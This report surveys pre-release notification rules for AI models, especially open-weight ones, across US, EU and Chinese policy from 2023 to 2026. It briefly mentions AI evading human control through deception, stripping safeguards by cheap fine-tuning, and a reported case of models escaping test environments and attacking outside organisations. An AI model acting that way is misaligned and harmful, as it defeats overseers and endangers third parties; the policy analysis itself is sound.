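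The scheme could start voluntarily, with developers paying a deposit that they would get back if they reported in good faith. A version set in law could punish false reports and protect developers from liability for what they disclosed. Kolt and colleagues thought this protection was needed because a duty to report test results might otherwise discourage companies from testing thoroughly. They also warned that governments would need secure systems and technical staff to use the reports.

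Kolt and colleagues explicitly included developers that publish their weights, but these developers would have few records of use or misuse, so their useful reports would come mostly before release. For biology, these reports would cover the relevant training data, the methods testers used to draw out dangerous abilities, and whether the model improved on existing tools. The comparison with existing tools would help a government assess marginal risk without relying on the developer's own conclusion.

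A second design from 2024, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, borrows a practice from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before attackers hear of it. In the AI version, the discovery is that a model has a dual-use capability, meaning one that could serve both protection and harm. The report passes through three sets of hands:

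- Finders discover the capability. They may be the developer's own staff, hired testers, independent researchers or government evaluators.
- A coordinator, preferably a US government office created by Congress, receives the reports, decides which are serious and passes them on.
- Defenders act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies, cybersecurity teams and firms that make synthetic DNA.

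Suppose a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into the computers that run power stations. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result, and the developer guards the weights more closely. Government teams then use the model to find weaknesses in the power stations' computers and have the operators fix them. If a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

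This plan gives defenders time only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Publishing the weights gives attackers the model, and people will soon discover what it can do. From then on, defenders must rely on measures that work without the developer's help, such as software fixes and DNA screening.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year. A report on a dangerous ability in a closed model could therefore give defenders several months to prepare before people can download a model with the same ability. Defenders get much less warning when an open-weight model is the first to have the ability.

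In that case the date of the report is crucial, and neither design sets one. Kolt and colleagues left open whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a set level of ability. An electricity company that needs six weeks to repair its control systems could finish in time if the report arrived two months before the weights. If both arrived on the same day, attackers would have six weeks to use the model against the company before the repairs were done.

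## 2023 to 2025: American reporting rules for large models, made and withdrawn

From October 2023 to January 2025, American policy required companies training the largest AI models to tell the federal government about them. Companies had to report when they planned a training run, long before they had a model to release. The requirement applied whether or not a company meant to publish the weights, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have made the reports regular. Over the same period, the department studied open weights separately, decided against restricting them, and left them out of new export controls.

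### The duty to report

The duty came from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which also dealt with jobs, privacy and immigration. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one.

A president needs statutory authority to make such a demand. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War–era law for ensuring the nation's defence. Among other powers, the Act lets the President require businesses to provide information, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. This power was enough to require companies to notify the government, but the order's reporting section did not let Commerce delay or forbid a release.

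The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, because such safeguards are easy to train away, as Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted (2023). The definition therefore already covered the main worry about open weights, that users can remove a model's safeguards.

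A model's capabilities cannot be tested before it is trained, so the order also set compute thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that California later used in SB 1047, its unsuccessful 2024 bill, and in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. By the usual formula for training compute, a biological model with 20 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 830 billion tokens. Companies also had to report any computing cluster they owned with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

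Developers had to tell the government about three things:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and any safety measures taken in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies that had run no such tests had nothing to hand over, which gave them a reason not to test, the problem Kolt and colleagues warned about.

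The second item, on who holds the weights and how they guard them, fits open-weight models badly because anyone can hold the weights once a developer has published them. The general threshold was also too high to affect open models at the time. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model, was well below it, so Meta could have published the model without reporting the training run, although a large enough computing cluster would have triggered a separate reporting duty.

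Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first round of reports at a Stanford event in January 2024, as Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) recounts. On 26 January the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. It later confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2024) that it had collected information this way. It has not published the answers or said how many companies replied. The Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

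### A notice every quarter

The survey was conducted only once, but in September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also received the encryption notices, proposed a permanent system. Anyone in the United States who carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, planned to do so within the next six months, or was acquiring a large enough computing cluster would have to email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The Bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

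The email could be short. The Bureau would reply with questions on the subjects in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, all of them large, and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is more than 330 hours each, compared with the five minutes it had once estimated for an encryption notice. Most of the difference comes from the follow-up questions. A bare notice of an upcoming training run would also have taken a few minutes, but the government would have learned little from it.

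If the rule had taken effect, a company planning to start a training run on 1 September 2025 would have had to include it in its 15 April notice, which would have covered everything planned up to 15 October. The Bureau would have learned of the run four and a half months before it began. A run planned for 16 October would first have appeared in the July notice, three months ahead. Companies that planned well in advance would therefore have given three to six months' warning of their training runs.

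Suppose that training ended in late November and the company published the weights on 1 February 2026. The Bureau would have known about the model for more than nine months but might not have known how dangerous it was. Answers to questions sent after the October notice would have been due while the model was still in training. If the Bureau had sent its next questions on 20 January, the answers, including test results for the finished model, would have been due on 19 February, 18 days after the weights were published. The Bureau might have avoided this delay with a well-timed clarifying question, but it would have needed to know the release date.

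The proposal did not require the company to give that date, though the Bureau could have asked about release plans under a catch-all heading for other safety and national security information. Publishing the weights would not have changed the company's reporting duties, because the proposal neither exempted open-weight models nor required a separate notice before release. People who altered a published model would have had to file a notice only if their own training run passed 10²⁶ operations, which excludes practically everyone who fine-tunes a model.

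The legal basis may explain the omission. The Bureau presented the reports largely as a study of the defence industry. The government wanted to know whether advanced models would be available to defence suppliers, reliable and secure against attack, so it could decide whether to intervene. It also wanted to prepare for hostile states and other groups using such models to develop weapons. A release date matters directly for the last aim and much less for the others.

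### The NTIA's three options

A different section of the executive order, on open weights, gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the President. The NTIA published the report in July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches* section compares restricting open weights, monitoring them, and either leaving them alone or promoting them.

Restrictions could mean a ban on publishing certain models, export controls, mandatory staged release, or official approval before the weights were released. They might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone trying to make a weapon, and might slow rival countries that build on American models. But the NTIA expected restrictions to hamper outside scrutiny and safety research, and to push talent and investment abroad. The risks would also remain if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Restrictions could also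 fail to cover some harmful models, because people were making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models far too small to count as dual-use foundation models.

Under the monitoring option, the government would hire specialists, gather test results from developers and others, and watch for evidence of unacceptable risk. It could then respond to a specific danger while most models stayed freely available. The NTIA's objections were mainly practical. Monitoring would be expensive, reporting would burden small companies most, and compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. If the government monitored badly, it would spend a lot of money without making anyone much safer.

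The third option ranged from doing nothing to supporting open models through subsidies and government purchasing. It would burden developers least and might help universities regain some of the role in AI research that they had lost to companies. But the government would know less about risks as they developed, and a model that created a new biological or cyber threat would be available to foreign states and amateurs.

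The public comments were just as divided. Anthony Barrett wanted developers to begin with a staged release and to hold back the weights until a sufficient period had passed without substantial harm. Databricks argued that the biggest risks it saw would come from prohibiting open weights, because of the losses to productivity, science and competition. They disagreed about what to do while the evidence was poor. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that none of the small studies published by then had measured how much a model deliberately trained on material such as virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. This gap also limits how reassuring the two studies of language models cited by Kapoor and colleagues can be.

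The NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. Its *Recommendations* set out a plan in which the government would collect evidence, compare it with danger thresholds fixed in advance, and act if a model crossed them. The possible actions included licensing models before release and banning the publication of weights.

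The plan relied on closed models for early warning. The NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway". If a closed model became able to break into industrial computers in March, and open models usually took nine months to catch up, officials would need to decide what to do by December. The NTIA accepted that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model.

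The agency also warned against relying on size to decide which models to watch. Llama 3 8B had beaten Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet only Llama 2 70B had enough parameters to meet the executive order's definition. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. The agency saw counts of parameters and operations as a first filter, to be followed by tests of what a model could do.

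The NTIA also recommended that the government define a set of models that should undergo testing before their weights became widely available, with the results made public as far as possible. It did not say who would run the tests or how long a developer would have to wait for them. The recommendation went further than monitoring usually does and came closer to a pre-release rule for open weights than anything in the reporting duty. A government could hardly have carried it out without some form of advance notice.

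If the government waits for evidence of danger from open models themselves, it may get that evidence only after a dangerous model is in circulation and the release can't be undone. The NTIA proposed watching closed models instead, which was reasonable as long as open models stayed behind and officials could see what the closed ones could do. The agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. The quarterly reports proposed six weeks later would have supplied some of the missing information.

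### Export controls that stopped at publication

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed new controls on exports of AI chips and, for the first time, on the weights of advanced models. The weights became item 4E091 on the list of goods and technology that may need an export licence. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law.

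The Bureau would normally refuse a licence, but companies based in 18 friendly destinations, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive the weights without one if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still use any of the models through an API.

Open weights were exempt, so a developer in California would have needed a licence to send a powerful model privately to a company in Brazil, but not to post it online. The Bureau explained that it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models, partly because developers had trained them with less computation and partly because closed developers kept their best methods secret. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattack, and small companies had built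 many of the leading translation tools on open models. The exemption followed the Bureau's general practice with published material, which it had also applied to most encryption code since 2021.

Open models also affected which closed models needed an export licence. The rule exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described the threshold as able to "float upwards". If someone published a model whose abilities would normally take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to achieve, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence. The AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the Energy Department would advise on where the threshold stood.

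The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when they could download a better one. This wrote the marginal-risk argument into law, with the moving baseline that Özcan and colleagues criticised. A single release could lift the controls from many other companies' models. The published model did not have to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised the American threshold by publishing a model's weights, without having to notify the US government beforehand.

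The rule dealt with derivative models more carefully than the encryption rule had. A company could download open weights, train them further and keep the result private without creating a controlled item, provided the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example above, it would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

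The exemption for open weights is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's case for controlling closed ones. The Bureau feared that a terrorist group might obtain a model once and keep it permanently, and that copies would then spread around the world, but publishing the weights makes this certain. The exemption was defensible only while open models were clearly weaker, and the rule had no automatic response if they caught up. If an open model had become the most capable available, 4E091 would not have covered it and would have stopped covering nearly all closed models too. The Bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks and to consider what action they might require.

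### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) had listed the proposal for quarterly reports as not final in November, and no final version followed, so no company ever had to send a quarterly notice. The survey of January 2024 remains the only publicly known collection of information from developers, and nobody outside the government can judge whether it was useful without seeing its results.

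Companies were due to start complying with the export rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

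The Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* still found no formal repeal. The licence requirement for closed weights therefore formally remained after the administration that wrote it had left office, though no exporter has had to obey it.

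The replacement took its name from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favoured open models. The plan described them as useful to start-ups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company, and described it as a strategic advantage for the United States if the rest of the world built on American models. It proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power, and left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

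This was close to the NTIA's third option, but included one part of the second. Under the plan, CAISI would also test the most advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The executive order of June 2026 took this approach further with a voluntary review. Developers did not have to notify anyone before publishing their weights.

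## 2024 to 2026: the European Union's two-week notification duty

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order behind the American reporting rules. The Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their most capable models, usually before training begins. This duty covers open-weight models as well as hosted ones. Developers do not have to wait for an answer before releasing a model.

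The duty also applies to developers outside Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the EU market, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duties fall on the developer who uploads the file, not on the site that hosts it. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from distribution, the duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans. The exclusion legally keeps the developer's release off the EU market, but people in Europe may still obtain the file.

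### Article 51: the most capable models

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities are "high-impact", which means that it is at least as capable as the best models available. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The Commission can change this figure or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules the Act empowers it to make.

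### Article 52: when the two weeks begin

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, gives developers at most two weeks to notify the Commission. The period starts when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the guidelines, the second trigger is the usual one. Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, the two weeks begin then. If it is lower, the developer must keep count during training and later development, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

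The training run for Llama 3.1 405B passed 10²⁵ operations about a quarter of the way through, but a developer planning the same run today would estimate the total at 3.8 × 10²⁵ before starting and would have to give notice within two weeks of that estimate. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply for the original model, because it released that model before the duties applied.

Recital 112, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, gives the reasons for this early notice. The notice allows the AI Office to anticipate a release and start talking to the developer. According to the recital, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after release. Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but recitals don't create duties of their own.

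The notice alone does little to serve this purpose. Under the guidelines, the developer should state the estimated amount of computation to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. These details don't show what the model will be able to do, when the developer will release it or whether the weights will be public. The AI Office would have to ask for that information. It encourages informal contact during training, when a developer might well volunteer its plans, and can now also send formal questions.

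### Contesting the classification

A developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still untrained. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the developer's response. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

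Developers cannot cite safeguards to argue that a model presents no systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a model with dangerous abilities still presents a systemic risk even if its safeguards are good, and its developer must manage that risk. This rule is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

A developer is more likely to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the best models. Under the guidelines, "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level, and the standard will move as the best models improve. Open-weight models have recently been several months behind the best closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model might therefore show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, even though it can do more than any model in the class could a year earlier. The American export rule had a similar moving baseline.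 The Commission has some defense against this argument, because the evidence must manifestly call the presumption into question and the Commission will consider how far the training compute exceeded the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model without a notice from the developer if the model rivals the leading models in ability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission lists tested capabilities, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal.

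If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer, and the duties count from the moment the model met the condition. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, with allowance for trade secrets.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

Articles 53 and 54 exempt developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and exempt those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing a model reveals little about either.

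To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. A model does not qualify if it is offered only on the developer's own site alongside paid advertisements, but the developer may sell optional support. The developer may also verify the identity of people who download the model and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as these restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly.

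The Act justifies the exemption by the contribution of open models to research and the economy, and by the transparency that openness already provides. The second reason fails for dangerous models. Published weights do not tell a regulator how much help a model would give someone attacking a hospital's network, and publishing them does not reduce the danger. The exemption therefore ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class, whatever its licence. Its developer then has all the ordinary duties and four more under Article 55:

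- to evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- to protect the model and the hardware behind it against theft and attack.

The last duty protects an open-weight model against theft only until release, because anyone can then download the weights for free. Incident reporting also becomes less effective once other people hold copies.

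### Who answers for an altered model

Anyone can alter an open-weight model. The Commission gives a person who does so a developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the person cannot find or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the threshold for the model's class, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model. A person who exceeds the limit when altering a systemic-risk model must send the Commission their own notice.

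Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would need roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 50 million times less than a third of the computation used to train it. The Commission recognised that few modifications would currently meet the threshold, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork, but it also lets a model stripped of its safeguards circulate without a new notice. The wider test, which refers to systemic risk, might still apply to such a model, though the Commission has given no example.

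Responsibility for small changes seems to stay with the original developer. The Commission holds people who make very large modifications responsible because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards, so its risk assessment before release should cover this.

### What the Code of Practice adds

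Article 55 lists duties without saying how to fulfil them. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how, and the Commission and the AI Board endorsed it on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents from developers.

The first document, a framework, describes how the company manages systemic risk in general. It sets out levels of risk, the safeguards each level would require, and when the company expects its models to reach a higher level. The company must also state whether governments can influence its decision to release a model and, if so, through what process. The wording appears to allow a company to answer that governments have no such influence. The second document, a model report, covers a single model and explains what risks the developer found, how it tested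 for them, what it did about them, and why it considers release justified.

The developer must finalize the framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release, and must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The model report is due by the time of release. The Code allows the developer to send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report.

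If a developer settles its training plan on 1 March 2027 and publishes the weights on 1 October, its deadlines would be as follows.

| Date | What the developer must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Notified the Commission |
| 12 April | Finished its framework |
| 19 April | Given the AI Office the framework |
| 1 October | Given the AI Office the model report, or arranged a delay |
| 22 October | Given the AI Office a delayed model report |

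The AI Office would have known of the model for more than six months by release, but might receive the full report three weeks after the weights became available for anyone to download. The Code makes no exception for open-weight models, even though the report is useful for them only if the Office reads it before release.

Other parts of the Code do take account of open weights. Developers must protect a model against theft only until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They need not protect it if it is less capable than a model already available to download, which is another use of the marginal-risk argument. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as one example of a suitable measure, so staged release is optional.

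*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists incident-reporting deadlines of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also allows simpler procedures for small companies, which may be exempt from some of the reporting.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Several signatories, such as Mistral and OpenAI, have published open weights, but Meta's absence is a significant gap because developers have used Llama so widely. Meta still has to obey the Act. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how they comply by other means, for example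 by comparing their measures with the Code's. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also order a developer to recall a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

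The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An AI Office document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* indicates that the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers if those discussions fall short.

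The best-known cases concern closed development. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. There is no public report of the Commission acting against an open-weight release. It is unclear which open-weight developers, if any, have sent notices, because the Commission keeps the information it receives confidential.

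The duty's effectiveness depends largely on whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Computation claims are slightly easier to check for open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters once the weights are released, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

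According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team, and the Commission had proposed 38 more posts. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A small team can read notices from a dozen companies, but it would find it much harder to test every new open-weight model before release.

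The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, did not relax the notification duty. The official text of Article 52 from July 2026 marks no amendments. The package mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, the Act's name for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment. This category is separate from systemic risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

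From 2 December 2026, the package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. Kapoor and colleagues had found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images. Because small models can produce these images, a notification duty that starts at 10²⁵ operations would have done little to prevent them.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

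The NTIA's warning against relying on size also applies to the European threshold. A developer can stay below 10²⁵ operations by using a more efficient design, or by distilling a stronger model whose training does not count toward the total. The developer then has no duty to notify, even if the model is dangerous.

Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model regardless of how much computation was used to train it. This works reasonably well for a hosted model, which the developer can still change after launch. For an open-weight model, designation would often come too late, because the Commission would usually learn of the model only at release. It could still require the developer to evaluate the model and report incidents. To designate an open-weight model before release, the Commission would need a tip-off or unusually good knowledge of what developers were training.

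Specialised models are harder still to cover, because the systemic-risk rules, including designation, apply only to general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, models that can only forecast the weather or play chess are not general-purpose, however much computation they use. A model that only designs proteins would presumably be excluded too. President Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

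The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried more that the threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, yet they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, speeding up the procedure for contesting it, or using measures of capability. A higher threshold would spare the AI Office notices about unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more open-weight models that might be dangerous once altered. Measuring capability would be more accurate, but the Commission wants notice before training, when a developer can only forecast the results.

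### Notice without a waiting period

Another objection is that the duty does not delay releases. Article 52 requires no waiting period, and the Commission does not have to approve a release. Under the Code, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before release but decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could send all its documents on time and publish the weights while officials were still reading them.

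Defenders of the Act can reply that early notice serves some of the purpose of a standstill. In the example above, the AI Office would have more than six months, much longer than a thirty-day standstill. It could ask about the release plans, arrange to test the model near the end of training, and object if the results were bad. The risk of a fine might also persuade a developer to wait, even if no rule required it.

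This reply assumes that the AI Office uses the time, but for most of those six months it has no finished model to test, and the notice does not show which models deserve attention. Recalling a model also achieves much less after the weights are public, because the Commission cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Its strongest powers over open-weight models are therefore useful mainly before release.

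It is unclear how far the AI Office can use those powers before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's life begins with its main training run, and developers must manage risks from then on. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) observed that the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic raises the same question, because the models were still in testing. If the Commission's view prevails, the AI Office can act on a notice while the weights are still private. Otherwise, it may learn about a dangerous open-weight model months in advance but have little power over it until the day of release.

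## 2023 to 2026: China's filing rules and the release of open weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. China's rules for these developers therefore matter to anyone who might use their models or be attacked with them. Until October 2026, those rules dealt mainly with public services such as chatbots. Since then, developers have had to register some models with the Commerce Ministry before releasing them abroad, and the ministry plans to replace registration with a licence.

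### What the 2023 measures cover

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. Under Article 17, providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot.

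The provider submits its own assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample drawn from it. Most of the questions concerned content, such as subversion, discrimination and invasions of privacy. Older rules on algorithms let providers file up to ten working days after launch, but regulators have generally expected chatbot providers to complete the filing before launch, so it works much like a licence.

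Posting weights for download does not by itself offer the public a service in this sense, so a developer that only published weights would appear to have no duty to file. Anyone in China who used those weights in a public chatbot would have to file. The large developers file for their own chatbots, but from those filings the regulator learns mostly how a model answers with its filters on, and little about what others could do with the weights after fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to open and closed models alike and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities than on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

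The standards committee addressed open release more directly in September 2025, in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework treats open release as a source of risk because models built on a published model can inherit its flaws, and criminals can more easily train harmful versions. But the framework is guidance and does not require anyone to notify the government before publishing weights.

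### Openness and control in Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source. In the second of his four views on AI, he also called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed with observers who concluded that Beijing had settled on open weights whatever the risk. He read the speech as a sign that the government wanted both to encourage open source and to control AI's risks, and had not yet decided how to balance the two.

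Signs of a tighter policy had already appeared. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. An article in The Wire China (2026) said the options went as far as barring public release. Yet Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted the weights on 27 July, a day early. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* recounts that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release.

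Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped that release, so officials must have judged the risk acceptable. They also had much to gain. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut American companies' prices. They also bring start-ups attention and investment, and let others supply the computing power, which helps companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

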